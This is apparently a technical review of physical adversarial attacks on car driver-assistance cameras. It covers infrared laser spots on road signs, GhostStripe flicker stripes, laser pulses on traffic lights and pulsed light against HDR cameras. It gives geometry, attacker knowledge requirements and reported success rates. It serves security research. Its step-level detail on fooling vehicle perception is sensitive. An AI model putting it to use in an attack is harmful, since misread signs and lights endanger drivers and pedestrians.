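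The remaining option is to buy the part. leebmann24's dealer listing, *BMW Camera-Based Driver-Assistance System*, links one part number to particular models and production dates, and warns end users not to install the part themselves. The dismantler AletoParts sells a used front camera from a BMW 3 Series, lists other models it fits, and accepts returns within 14 days. Such used cameras usually cost hundreds of euros rather than thousands. The list of matching models also shows how far knowledge of one camera carries over to other cars.

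An attacker who buys a used camera can measure properties that no document gives, including how it responds to infrared light. The difficulty depends on the camera's design. The A8's camera sends its data to a separate controller. Morillon and Robichon, who compared front cameras from Continental and HL Klemove for the consultancy Yole, describe both as all-in-one units, with the sensor and the processing in one housing. A camera of that kind normally outputs a list of detected objects rather than pictures, so the attacker needs some skill to get the images out of it.

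### Which source gives what

The table summarizes what each kind of source normally offers for a production car. "Public" includes documents that cost money. "Measurable" means someone with the car or the camera could find the information out. The table omits patents, datasets and open projects because they rarely describe the camera in a particular production car.

| Parameter | Manuals, repair documents, press pages | Supplier pages, sensor datasheets | Teardown reports | The car or a used camera |
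|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mounting place | Public | Undisclosed | Public | Measurable on the car |
| Resolution | Undisclosed | Public | Public | Measurable |
| Field of view | Public for some cars | Public | Public | Measurable |
| Frame rate | Undisclosed | Public as a maximum | Public as a maximum, if the report names the sensor | Measurable |
| Shutter type | Undisclosed | Public | Public, if the report names the sensor | Measurable |
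| Infrared filter | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed in free summaries | Measurable |
| Exposure control | Undisclosed | Undisclosed, except for the sensor's limits | Undisclosed | Measurable in part |
| Image processing | Undisclosed | Undisclosed, except in general terms | Undisclosed, except for the processor's name | Measurable in part |

The lower three rows matter most to an attacker who works with light, while the upper rows list the figures used to sell cameras. The filter is the easiest of the three to measure, because a buyer can get a good indication with a lamp in a few minutes. Exposure and processing change with the scene, so a buyer can record the camera's behavior in many situations without learning the full rule behind them.

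### How one study tested a car for infrared sensitivity

Carmakers say so little about infrared filters that Sato and colleagues find it hard to judge how common infrared-sensitive cameras are. They cite a book chapter on infrared sensors and two company web pages, one of them Mobileye's "About" page, for the claim that some production cars lack the filter. They name only one car, saying that "to the best of our knowledge" its cameras have no infrared filters, and cite *I Can See the Light* for this.

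Wang, Yao and colleagues first pointed infrared LEDs at two recent Sony sensors not designed for infrared use. Both recorded the light, one more strongly than the other.

They then shone infrared light at the production car and watched how it reacted. They don't report opening any of its cameras or measuring which wavelengths the glass lets through.

In one test, the team built infrared LEDs into a small model traffic light. The people present saw no light, but the car's display showed a red signal and, with a stronger source, a stop line as well. The car didn't react to weak sources, and even the strongest worked only up to about 10 metres. In another test, the team used infrared light to blind two of the car's three forward cameras and aimed more of it at the third. The display showed a car, a truck and a pedestrian, although there was only one vehicle ahead. When the team blinded all three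 cameras, the car warned that its front camera was blocked or blinded. Blinding a side camera triggered the same kind of warning, and in that case the team could also show the image the camera recorded.

This is good evidence that near-infrared light reaches the car's sensors. The car reacted in several different ways to light that people couldn't see, and it is hard to think of another explanation for all of them. It is less certain that the cameras have no filter at all. Filters weaken infrared light but don't remove all of it, so light from a bright lamp a few metres away might get through a poor one. A comparison with a filtered camera, like the one Kühr and colleagues made in 2026 with their rotating display, would have helped, but the 2021 study has none.

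The gap is bigger for attacks on road signs, because Wang, Yao and colleagues aimed their lamps into the cameras, while the laser attack relies on the much weaker light that a sign scatters towards the car. In the 2021 study, one of the Sony sensors could not detect infrared light reflected from a wall at all. The team based its proposed defence on this difference between infrared and visible light, since a visible lamp leaves a reflection on the road and an infrared one does not. They made exceptions for some surfaces, including car paint, and excluded road signs from the check because signs are smooth. So a car that reacts to an infrared lamp might or might not detect an infrared spot on a stop sign. Sato and colleagues showed that unfiltered research cameras do detect it, but they didn't test the car in question.

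Besides night vision, Wang, Yao and colleagues give cost as a reason why a carmaker would leave the filter out. They put a camera at about $1,000 and a filter at $100 to $150, which would add 10% to 15% to the cost of each camera. These prices come from a distributor's page for a depth-camera starter kit and an optics supplier's catalogue of filters, and neither is good evidence of what a carmaker pays. By comparison, IHS estimated that the A8's entire driver-assistance controller cost $365.75 to make. Mass-produced phone cameras usually have an infrared filter too, so the filter can't be that expensive in bulk. The night-vision argument is stronger, but it only gives a possible motive and doesn't show what any carmaker did.

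An attacker in 2021 could not have found any of this in a manual. The researchers needed the car itself, and anyone checking a model that nobody has publicly tested would need one of those cars too.

### Why the information goes out of date

A car's model name can stay the same for decades while the camera behind the windscreen changes several times. Audi's press page with the 40-degree camera and its training manual for the 2019 car both describe the "A8", but they cover generations with different electronics, and a reader going by the name alone could mistakenly combine them.

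Cameras also change within one generation of a car. The dealer's listing for the BMW camera ties the part to production dates, which for one version of the 3 Series run from May 2019 to December 2020. Cars built later probably have a different part, though the differences may not matter to an attacker. The MarkLines teardown appeared in June 2020, so even if it is accurate about the car examined, it could be wrong about a 3 Series from 2022.

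Suppliers revise their products too. Verpraet's report shows that "S-Cam4" already covered both single-lens and triple-lens cameras at its launch, so a reader can't tell how many lenses a camera has from an article that gives only the family name. The trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International later reported on an S-Cam 4.8, which ZF promoted as a way for carmakers to refine emergency braking and lane keeping. Carmakers can also change supplier, or buy the same function from two suppliers for different markets.

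Teardowns come out late because somebody has to buy the finished product first. IHS dated the A8 controller to 2018 and assumed it would stay in production for two years. The overview came out in December 2019, when that period was nearly over. TechInsights published its summary of the 2024 Passat's camera in August 2025. Attackers will often find no teardown for the newest cars, and those who target any passing car have to deal with many generations of hardware at once.

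A software update may change a camera's images by altering the exposure rule or the way the processor removes noise, even though the part number stays the same. Resolution, lens and filter are fixed in the hardware, so an update can't change them. The 2021 test is therefore still good evidence about these features in cars that were on the road then, unless an owner has replaced the cameras, but it doesn't cover cameras the manufacturer has installed since.

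## Where the camera sits relative to the sign, and how precisely an attacker must know it

Even an attacker who has taken apart an identical camera doesn't know exactly where a passing car's camera will be when it photographs the sign. The sign stays in one place, and anyone can see where the camera sits behind a parked car's windscreen, but the car's path past the sign depends on the driver, the load and the traffic.

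### What is fixed and what varies

The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) publishes the US rules for road signs free of charge in the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD). The *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023) requires a stop sign to be at least 30 inches (0.76 m) wide on a single-lane road and 36 inches (0.91 m) on a multi-lane one. The minimum width of a speed limit sign varies more, from 24 inches (0.61 m) on ordinary single-lane roads to 48 inches (1.22 m) on freeways.

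FHWA also recommends that signs normally stand on the right-hand side of the road and face the traffic at a right angle. The bottom edge must be at least 5 feet (1.5 m) above the road in rural areas and 7 feet (2.1 m) where people are likely to park or walk. Signs should normally stand at least 12 feet (3.7 m) from the edge of the lanes, but on a cramped street they can be as little as 1 foot (0.3 m) from the kerb. Most of these figures are minimums, with exceptions for curves, slopes and tight spaces, and there is generally no maximum height. An attacker can use them to estimate the position of a typical sign but has to measure the position of any particular one.

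This information stays current much longer than information about cameras. FHWA gave the states two years from January 2024 to adopt the current edition of the MUTCD. A revision took effect in March 2026, but it consists of minor technical corrections and editorial changes, according to the Federal Register (2026). FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition, Revision 1 Supplemental Summary of Changes* lists no changes that affect the sizes, heights or distances above.

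The camera's place in the car is also easy to find out. An attacker who expects a low saloon and gets a tall SUV might misjudge the camera's height by roughly 0.3 m.

Other factors vary between cars or from moment to moment. A car 1.8 m wide in a 3.6 m lane can drift 0.9 m to either side without leaving the lane. Heavy luggage lowers the rear of the car and tips the camera upwards, while braking tips it downwards. A truck in front can hide the sign until the car is close. The faster the car approaches the sign, the fewer frames the camera captures. At 50 km/h and 30 frames a second, it captures one about every 46 cm.

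### How big the sign looks, and from what angle

The simplest model of a camera treats the lens as a pinhole. The width of a sign in the image is then

$$w = \frac{f \, W}{d}$$

where $w$ is the width in pixels, $f$ the camera's focal length in pixels, $W$ the real width of the sign and $d$ the distance to it along the road. The focal length in pixels follows from two camera specifications, the width of the image in pixels, $N$, and the horizontal field of view, $\theta$:

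$$f = \frac{N/2}{\tan(\theta/2)}$$

The camera that Sato and colleagues used for most of their 2024 infrared tests produces images 1,920 pixels wide and has a 60-degree horizontal field of view, so $f$ is about 1,663 pixels. The values in the table are for this camera and a sign 0.75 m wide, about the size of the smaller stop sign, on a straight road with the camera pointing straight ahead. A kerbside sign next to the car's lane is typically 3 m to the side of the camera, and a sign on a rural road is typically 6 m to the side.

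| Distance along the road | Width of the sign in the image | Angle to a sign 3 m to the side | Angle to a sign 6 m to the side | Effect of a 0.3 m error in camera height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 25 pixels | 3.4° | 6.8° | 0.3° |
| 30 m | 42 pixels | 5.7° | 11.3° | 0.6° |
| 12 m | 104 pixels | 14.0° | 26.6° | 1.4° |
| 10 m | 125 pixels | 16.7° | Out of view | 1.7° |

The kerbside sign leaves the picture when the car is about 5.2 m away, and the rural sign when it is about 10.4 m away, so an attack has to work before the car gets that close. The distance at which the car first detects the sign is less certain. Wang and colleagues started each test of commercial cars about 50 m from the sign, because none of the cars normally detected it from that far away. If a production camera resembles the research camera, the sign is only a few dozen pixels wide when the software first reads it.

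An image that small can't hold much detail. A spot a third as wide as the sign would span about 8 pixels at 50 m and 35 at 12 m. Sato and colleagues began their driving tests at 12 m, so those tests don't show whether the infrared spot would work at the distances where a car may first read the sign.

The last column shows that an attacker can guess the camera's height with little loss. An error of 0.3 m changes the angle by less than two degrees at 10 m, and by much less farther away. Drifting within the lane matters somewhat more. If the car moves up to 0.9 m to either side of its expected path, the angle to the kerbside sign at 10 m can be anything from about 12° to 21°. The choice of lane matters even more, because a camera in the next lane can't see the kerbside sign at 10 m.

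The viewing angle changes more as the car approaches the sign than it does from any drift within the lane. It grows from about 3° at 50 m to 30° when the kerbside sign leaves the camera's view. Every passing car goes through most of this range, so the attacker has to prepare for it even if they know the car's exact position in the lane.

Pitch, the up-and-down tilt of the car, turns the camera without moving it much, so it should make little difference to an attack on the sign itself. One degree of pitch shifts everything near the middle of the picture by about 29 pixels, which is more than half the width of the sign at 30 m. But the camera still views the sign from nearly the same direction, and the software searches the picture for the sign wherever it is.

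The geometry also suggests that the viewing angle affects some attacks more than others. In an ideal pinhole camera, a flat sign parallel to the image sensor keeps its shape wherever it appears in the picture, and so does a matt sticker on the sign. A laser spot is more sensitive to the angle because its grainy speckle pattern depends on the direction from which the camera sees it. Real lenses distort the picture, and real signs are seldom perfectly square to the road, so the angle has some effect on stickers too.

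### What the infrared tests found

Sato and colleagues tested their attack with the camera in 14 indoor positions. They prepared the attack with the camera 2 m from the sign and 1 m to the side of the laser, then moved the camera to the other positions without preparing the attack again. Moving the camera sideways weakened the attack more than moving it nearer or farther away, but success rates stayed high, particularly for sideways moves of up to 1 m.

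The team's explanation fits the geometry. Before the classifier labels a sign, the software crops the picture around it and resizes the crop, which cancels most of the effect of distance. Their classifiers took 60 by 60 pixel images. By the pinhole relation, a 0.75 m sign is 60 pixels wide at about 21 m, so at shorter distances the camera records at least as much detail as the classifier uses. A change of viewing angle alters the speckle, and resizing can't undo that. The attack got weaker even though the team had prepared it with random rotations and other variations of the picture.

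Moving the camera sideways, from right beside the laser to 1.5 m away, also dimmed the spot in the image by up to 18%. The team considered this negligible compared with the effects of the spot's size and the laser's distance from the sign.

Sato and colleagues conclude that the car's position in a lane 3.0 to 3.6 m wide has no major impact on the attack. If the laser stood straight in front of the sign, as in their other indoor tests, the camera saw the sign from about 27° to the side when they prepared the attack, and one more metre sideways would have made that 45°. On the road, moving one metre farther from a kerbside sign changes the angle by only about 2° at 30 m and 5° at 10 m. Their test was therefore much harsher than a metre of drift in a lane, which makes their conclusion stronger at a distance.

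The attacker's position also matters, but the attacker can choose it. When the team moved the laser 20° to either side of where they had prepared the attack, it still succeeded every time against three of the four combinations of sign and classifier. For the fourth, which used a stop sign, the attack success rate dropped to 50% on one side and 70% on the other.

Distance had a much larger effect on some detectors, which search the whole picture and so don't start from a resized crop. The team prepared an attack for each detector with the camera 6 m from the sign and tested it at 4, 5, 6 and 7 m. On the speed limit sign, it always worked. On the stop sign, the results depended on the detector:

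| Detector | 4 m | 5 m | 6 m | 7 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| YOLOv5 | 10% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| YOLOv3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Faster R-CNN first picks out regions of the image and then classifies each one, so it works much like a separate classifier. The two YOLO detectors do both in one pass, and Sato and colleagues suspect that this lets them use more of the image as a whole. Moving the camera one metre made the attack on YOLOv3 fail every time. By the pinhole relation, moving from 6 m to 7 m makes the sign about 14% smaller in the image, and moving from 6 m to 5 m makes it 20% larger.

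An attack that works only between 5 m and 7 m is nearly useless for hiding a sign from an approaching car. At 50 km/h, the car covers that distance in about 0.14 seconds, and its software has had plenty of time to read the sign before then. Knowing the car's position more precisely wouldn't help, because the car still has to drive through all the other distances. The attacker would need an attack that works over a wider range. The team didn't include changes in size among the random variations it used to prepare the attack, so adding them might have widened the range.

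In a two-stage design, the victim's detector may crop the picture slightly off-centre, which can also affect the attack. The team simulated this by shifting the crops at random and found the attack robust to shifts of up to 8% of the sign's size. Larger shifts increasingly spoiled the attack on the stop sign, but the one on the speed limit sign kept working. For a sign 30 m away, 8% is about 3 pixels. The attacker can't control errors that small or measure them from the roadside.

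### Attacks that have to follow the camera

Sending light straight into the lens, as the 2021 study *I Can See the Light* did with infrared lamps, is different because the light has to follow the car.

In *Rolling Colors*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested how hard this tracking is when the target is a traffic light rather than a sign. They sent short laser pulses into a camera with a rolling shutter, so each pulse coloured only some rows of the image. If the coloured stripe covered the traffic light, the software could mistake red for green or green for red.

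Yan and colleagues assume an attacker who has no physical or digital access to the victim's car, before or during the attack. The attacker may identify the car's camera and recognition system from public information or by reverse engineering, and may get the same camera or car to practise with. For instance, the attacker could drive a car of the same model through the junction beforehand and record how the traffic light looks. But the victim's camera remains a black box. They acknowledge that the attacker must know how often the camera takes a picture, or the stripe will drift through the image.

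The attacker also can't know exactly when each exposure starts, so where the stripe appears is partly luck. The camera's pitch also affects whether the stripe covers the lamp. With the research camera from the infrared study, the 20 cm lamp of a normal traffic light would be about 11 pixels wide at 30 m. One degree of pitch would move it by more than twice that width, possibly out of the stripe.

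In stationary tests, the angle of the laser mattered more than its distance. Most successes came within 45° of the direction the camera pointed, at distances from 1 to 20 m. The team's best explanation is that the stripe gets fainter at larger angles. Across five cameras and two recognition systems, the attack turned red to green in about 21% of cases and green to red in about 45%. The team used a traffic light with lamps half the normal width, so they applied the pinhole relation and doubled its distances to compare it with a real one.

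Yan and colleagues then studied the problem of a moving car in parts. They first put the laser inside the car, where it could stay pointed at the camera, and drove at 5 to 20 km/h. The attack fooled the software over a series of consecutive images in 23 of 27 trials (85%). In the most successful trials, the wrong reading lasted more than a second.

Next, a researcher stood at the roadside, 40 to 80 m from the car, and followed the camera by hand. The camera was near the top of the windscreen, and the car drove at up to 20 km/h. The team counted the aim as successful in 77 of 88 trials. (They give this as 89.8%, but the numbers work out to 87.5%.)

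The attack as a whole did much worse, changing the reading of the traffic light in 25 of the 88 trials (28.4%). Red was read as green in 16 of 38 trials and green as red in 9 of 50, the opposite of the pattern in the stationary tests.

If aiming successfully and fooling the software were independent, the first two results would predict success in about 75% of trials ($0.875 \times 0.852$), but the actual rate was well under half of that. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the unsteady light from manual aiming, which suggests that a trial could count as successfully aimed even if the light didn't reach the lens steadily enough to fool the software. They expect automatic aiming to improve the results. But at 50 km/h the car would cross the attacker's view two and a half times as fast as it did at 20 km/h.

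The team had no self-driving production car to test, so they replayed their best results in a driving simulator. The simulated car started to brake or move within half a second of a sudden change in the reading, and in some cases it ran a red light and collided with other traffic. Because the team replayed only their best results, the simulation shows what a successful attack could lead to, but not how often that would happen.

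### Which attacks need an exact position

For an attack that stays on the sign, such as a sticker or a poster, the attacker needs to know only a range of camera distances and angles, which they can work out from the road, the sign and the rough height of a windscreen camera. The same applies to the infrared laser, although it is more sensitive to angle, because the attacker aims it at the sign once and doesn't have to follow any car.

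The range of distances an attack must cover depends on its goal. Against a car with spatial memorization, an attack that hides a sign has to work at every distance where the camera could detect the sign, while a false sign needs to work at only one distance.

To attack the lens, an attacker must know the camera's exact position for as long as the effect has to last. An error of 0.3 m hardly matters to someone attacking the sign, but it makes a narrow beam miss the lens. The attacker needs a clear view of the car and equipment that can track it, because studying manuals or buying the same car won't reveal where the target will be in the next second. A threat model that lists only what the attacker knows about the camera therefore omits tracking, the hardest part of such an attack.

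## Attacking without seeing the camera's images

An attacker who has worked out where a car's camera will be still can't see the images it takes of the sign, because they stay inside the car unless someone steals or leaks them. Sato and colleagues assume this limitation in both versions of their threat model, even though their attack depends on how an infrared spot looks in those images.

### What the images would show, and what can replace them

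The victim's images would show how bright the spot appears at the camera's actual exposure. In the 2024 indoor tests, the same spot added less brightness to the picture as the room got lighter, because the camera automatically reduced its sensitivity. The images would also show the spot's colour, which differs between sensors, and the random noise that changes from frame to frame. The attacker could also run the images through a detector to estimate how the car's software crops the sign.

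Seeing whether an attempt worked would probably help an attacker even more, because they could adjust one that failed. Without the camera's images, they have to prepare everything in advance and guess the result from how the car behaves.

According to *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021), researchers designing earlier physical attacks assumed that the lens, sensor and image processing would leave the attacker's pattern intact. The same paper describes attacks that target individual camera types by exploiting slight differences in how cameras form a picture. If such small differences can decide whether an attack works, an attacker who has never seen the victim's images has reason to doubt that an attack will succeed.

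An attacker who can't see the images from a vehicle's camera can approximate them most closely with a similar camera. Sato and colleagues photographed a sign with and without the spot, averaged several frames to reduce noise, and subtracted the picture without the spot from the one with it. The difference is what the spot adds to each pixel, and a program can add it anywhere on a clean picture of the sign. They photographed only some combinations of spot size and brightness, and generated the ones in between with a neural network designed to turn similar photographs into slow-motion video.

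*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) describes two more general methods. One uses digital images paired with photographs of their physical versions. The other trains a neural network to imitate the difference between the digital and photographed versions. Both simulations are accurate only to the extent that the attacker's camera matches the victim's.

### Preparing for many possible pictures

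An attacker can also prepare for many possible pictures at once. Early digital attacks often stopped working after small changes to the image, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) recalls that some researchers therefore dismissed physical attacks as a threat. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered with expectation over transformation, the method that Sato and colleagues later adapted. Its objective is

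$$\max_{x'}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y_{adv}\mid t(x'))\big]\;-\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),\,t(x))\big]$$

- $x$ is the original image or surface, and $x'$ is the altered version that the program is looking for.
- $t$ is one random change, such as a rotation or a drop in brightness. $T$ is the range of changes the attacker expects, including how likely each one is.
- $t(x')$ is the altered object as the camera might record it.
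- $P(y_{adv}\mid t(x'))$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the attacker's chosen label, $y_{adv}$, for that picture.
- $\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}$ is the average over random changes drawn from $T$.
- $d$ measures how different the altered and original versions look, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the program gives to keeping that difference small.

The program can't average over every possible change, so it draws a new random sample at each step.

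Everything the attacker believes about the camera goes into $T$. Athalye and colleagues concede that finding the true range of changes would require modelling all the physics perfectly. Their approximation, which included camera noise, lighting and their 3D printer's colour errors, worked well. They found that a wider range generally requires a larger alteration. An attacker who knows little about the camera can therefore compensate to some extent by widening $T$, but probably needs a more conspicuous sticker or a larger or brighter spot.

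The infrared version of the objective doesn't aim for a particular label, and it leaves out the second term because people can't see the spot. Its random changes didn't include shifts in hue, such as one sensor recording a spot as purple and another recording it as orange.

### Control over the wrong answer

Sato and colleagues tested the infrared attack on four cameras. The first number in each cell is the ASR, and the second is the SCR (how often the simulation predicted the wrong answer). The names in brackets are the datasets the team used to train each classifier.

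| Sign and classifier | Main automotive camera | Raspberry Pi camera | Webcam | Second automotive camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign (ARTS, US signs) | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 20% |
| Stop sign (GTSRB, German signs) | 100% / 70% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 90% / 90% |
| Speed limit (ARTS, US signs) | 100% / 100% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Speed limit (LISA, US signs) | 100% / 100% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 100% |

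The attack nearly always caused a mistake, but not always the predicted one. For the speed limit sign, the SCR fell to 0% on the Raspberry Pi camera and, with only one of the two classifiers, on the webcam. (The paper's text reads as if this were true of the webcam in general.) The team attributes the drop to the colour of the spot, which depends on the sensor and so makes the simulation less accurate.

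Judging by the table, an attacker who knows the camera poorly may lose control over which wrong answer the model gives long before losing the ability to cause one. Some of this pattern follows from the definitions. A trial counts towards the SCR only if the model gives the predicted wrong answer, so the SCR can't be higher than the ASR. But the definitions can't explain a gap between an ASR of 100% and an SCR of 0%.

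The team also doesn't say whether it photographed the spot again with each camera. If it reused the main camera's pictures, the zeros show what happens when the attacker practises on the wrong camera. If it took new pictures, the zeros show that the simulation can be wrong even with the right camera.

Even with an SCR of 0%, the model may have given the same unpredicted label every time. A single test picture from the right camera would then have been enough for the attacker to learn which label to expect.

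Other results from the same study suggest that the conclusion holds better for speed limit signs than for stop signs. When the team replaced its neural network with a simpler method for filling in the missing spot pictures, the attack on one speed limit classifier still succeeded every time, but the SCR fell from 100% to 0%. In night drives with the second automotive camera, the classifiers misread the speed limit sign in at least 89% of frames and gave the predicted label in at most 6%.

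With the stop sign, the attacker's control over the label and the attack's success sometimes dropped together. When moving the laser to the side weakened the attack on one stop sign classifier, the SCR dropped exactly as far as the ASR, because the classifier gave either the predicted wrong answer or the right one. The stop sign attack also failed in brighter light and, against some detectors, at other distances. But in daytime drives with the second automotive camera, one classifier misread the stop sign in every frame and gave the predicted label in only 10% to 54% of them.

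Athalye and colleagues, by comparison, aimed for a particular wrong label. They 3D-printed a turtle meant to be classified as a rifle and a baseball meant to be classified as an espresso, and photographed each 100 times. The classifier was wrong about the turtle in 98 photographs and labeled it a rifle in 82. It was wrong about the baseball in 90 and labeled it an espresso in 59. The researchers knew the classifier completely, so the difference comes mostly from the gap between the simulated pictures and the real ones.

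The evidence supports a weaker version of the conclusion. An attacker who will accept any misreading of the sign can do without the victim's images more easily than one who wants it read as a particular speed limit, but both attacks fail if the attacker is wrong enough about what those images look like.

### When the attack has to match the camera's timing

A laser spot stays on the sign regardless of how the camera times its exposures, but the attack in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) depends on that timing. The system, GhostStripe, lights a sign with coloured lamps that flicker too fast for people to notice. A rolling-shutter camera records different colours in different rows, so coloured stripes appear across the sign in the image.

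In this threat model, the attacker knows the camera's focal length, sensor size, resolution and frame rate, which are assumed to be obtainable from datasheets or by reverse engineering. The attacker doesn't know the exposure time but calculates it on the spot, using a model of how it depends on the surrounding light. The attacker can also run the victim's recognition model and measure the car's distance as it approaches.

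If the flicker doesn't repeat in step with the frame rate, the stripes roll up or down the sign and the model's output keeps changing. The sign covers more rows as the car gets closer, so the attacker needs the distance and the other specifications to work out how many. With the published figures for the team's camera, a sign 0.75 m high covers about 150 rows at 20 m. The camera starts exposing all of these rows within a span of about 4.5 milliseconds, and the whole frame lasts 33 milliseconds.

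Guo and colleagues built two versions of GhostStripe. GhostStripe1 keeps the stripes still, but at a random height on the sign, because the attacker doesn't know when each frame begins. It therefore uses expectation over transformation to find stripes that work on average over all vertical shifts. GhostStripe2 removes most of that uncertainty, so its stripes only need to work for shifts of up to a tenth of the sign's height. At 20 m, the attacker must know when each frame begins to within about half a millisecond.

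To get this information, the attacker clamps a sensor onto the camera's power wire inside the victim's car. The sensor detects when each frame starts and signals the lamps by radio. Guo and colleagues suggest that a garage could install it during maintenance. Someone with that access is not an outside attacker, so the result for forcing a chosen label belongs to a different threat model from the result for causing any mistake.

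The table gives the outdoor results for a stop sign and a car driving at about 10 km/h. Both versions of GhostStripe were tested with a white-box attacker. The last column is the share of all frames that received the most common wrong label or, for GhostStripe2, the label the attacker chose.

| Attack | What the attacker matches | Misread frames | Frames with the main wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
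| Random stripes | Nothing | Almost none | Almost none |
| Prepared stripes without timing | Nothing while the car passes | 54.5% | 22.4% |
| GhostStripe2 without tracking the car | Frame rate and frame start, for one car position | 48.2% | 35.3% |
| GhostStripe1 | Frame rate and car position | 81.5% | About 50% |
| GhostStripe2 | Frame rate, frame start and car position | At least 89.5% in every run | 83.2% |

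These figures are averages over runs, except for the 89.5%. The better-known success rates of 94% and 97% come from the best runs. Knowing when each frame starts had some effect on how often the model was wrong, but a much larger effect on whether its wrong answer stayed the same. This agrees with the infrared results.

For part of this work, another camera of the same model was a good substitute for the target. The team measured the delay between the sensor's signal and the start of the frame on one camera, then used that delay to place a stripe in the image from a second. The stripe was off by at most 6 rows out of 1,088.

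GhostStripe also works with a poor estimate of the exposure time, as long as the real one is short. In tests on a scale model of a road, attacks prepared for one short exposure worked over a wide range of others. At 1/500 of a second, the stripes started to blur, and the attacker could get the chosen label reliably only when the sign was near. At 1/250 of a second, the attacker could no longer get the chosen label at all, but the recognition model still often misread the sign at short distances.

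In a follow-up paper, *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the attack on a second camera. It worked there too, though less well with wide-angle lenses, which make the sign smaller in the picture. In bright surroundings, the attack also weakened faster with distance on a sign with a reflective coating than on a matt one. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that an effective attack becomes difficult if the attacker can't find the camera's specifications.

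### Pulsed light against cameras that merge exposures

*Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) describes a timing attack that needs far less information. It targets HDR cameras that take exposures one after another and then merge them. The merging software relies on the light staying about the same between exposures. The attacker shines pulsed light at the camera, so some exposures receive more of it than others and are no longer consistent with each other.

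In a simple model, the camera estimates the brightness of each point $x$ in the scene as a weighted average of its $n$ exposures. A pulse that hits only exposure $k$ makes this estimate too high by

$$\Delta(x)=E_f(x)\cdot\frac{w_k(x)}{w_1(x)+\dots+w_n(x)}$$

where $E_f$ is the added light and $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the weights of the exposures. A later processing step may respond by darkening the whole picture, so adding light can make the image darker.

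The attacker needs a clear line of sight, and the camera must merge successive exposures. Domeke and colleagues don't expect the attack to work on HDR sensors that capture the whole brightness range at once. The attacker doesn't need the camera's raw exposures, firmware or settings, and doesn't need to know its merging method, exposure schedule or exact frame rate. The team chose a pulse rate that fits several common frame rates, and the attacker doesn't have to synchronise the pulses with the camera.

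The team first tested seven cameras indoors, at close range and in dim light. Its controls were a steady light of matching brightness and a light that flashed at random intervals.

| Camera | Frames at least 80% darker than with steady light | Frames at least 80% darker than with random flashes | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% | Some frames very dark |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% | Whole picture dark |
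| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 8.0% | Mostly brighter, some dark frames |
| Raspberry Pi AI Camera | 0% | 0% | Brighter |
| Kodak PixPro FZ45 | 0% | 0% | Brighter than with steady light |
| onn Indoor Camera | 0% | 0% | Lower contrast in parts of the picture |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera, without HDR | 1.0% | 6.3% | Mixed |

The percentages compare the attack with a scene already lit by a lamp. In one comparison on the Wyze camera, the median brightness was 11.2 without added light, 68.2 with steady light and 9.0 under attack, so the attacked picture was only slightly darker than the one without added light. The pulses still had their own effect, because the camera switched on its night lighting in all ten attack trials and in none of the controls.

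The results from the camera without HDR count against the proposed mechanism. In both comparisons, more than a quarter of its frames lost at least half their brightness, a larger share than for most of the HDR cameras. Domeke and colleagues acknowledge that strong light can also disturb a camera without HDR. Their main evidence for an HDR-specific effect is the very dark frames from the iPhone and the Wyze camera.

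The eighth device was a comma 3X, which runs the driver-assistance program Openpilot. It was in a parked car with the light directly in front of it. In 23% of frames, a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness. A speed limit sign in the same scene became at least 21% brighter in every frame, and its measured contrast with the background increased, although the team also saw glare around it. The display stopped showing a planned path, but the team couldn't tell which part of the software was responsible. The team didn't test whether any software misread the sign.

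The effect was weak in good light. On the iPhone, the attack shifted the median brightness by about 60 levels in the dark, but by only about 5 at 239 lux, roughly a quarter as bright as a heavily overcast day. The effect also weakened with distance and when the light pointed away from the camera.

GhostStripe needs exposures shorter than about 2 milliseconds to work over a long distance. Guo and colleagues argue that driving cameras normally meet this condition because longer exposures blur moving objects, but they cite a general guide to shutter speeds for photographers. Domeke and colleagues cite one sensor design with exposures of about 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds. If a car's camera merges long exposures into every picture, the stripes may be much fainter than in the GhostStripe tests.

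The camera has the separate exposures, which the attacker lacks, and these could help with defence. In a simulation, the team had the software discard any exposure with abnormal brightness. The software caught the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases, but the team had corrupted only the longest exposure each time.

### How much each attack needs to know about the picture

The table ranks the attacks by how much the attacker must know about how the camera forms its picture, from least to most. The order is a judgement, since the studies used different cameras and measured different things. The ranking doesn't count knowledge of the recognition software, which every attack here except the pulsed light needs in some form. Even the attacker in the last row receives only a timing signal and never sees a picture from the victim's car.

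| Attack | What the attacker must know about the picture | What the attacker can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Pulsed light at an HDR camera | That the camera merges successive exposures | A disturbed picture, which may turn out brighter or darker |
| Printed sticker or poster | A plausible range of brightness, angle and noise | A mistake, and often the chosen one |
| Rotating infrared display | That the camera has no infrared filter and that its exposure is probably long enough | A mistake, mainly in the dark and from farther away |
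| Infrared laser spot | That the camera has no infrared filter, and how the spot looks on a similar camera | A mistake, but not reliably the predicted one |
| Laser stripe over a traffic light | How often the camera takes a picture | The wrong colour in some attempts, partly by luck |
| GhostStripe1 | Focal length, sensor size, resolution, frame rate, estimated exposure, and the car's distance at every moment | A fairly steady mistake that the attacker can't choose |
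| GhostStripe2 | All of this, and the moment when each frame starts | The chosen mistake in most frames |

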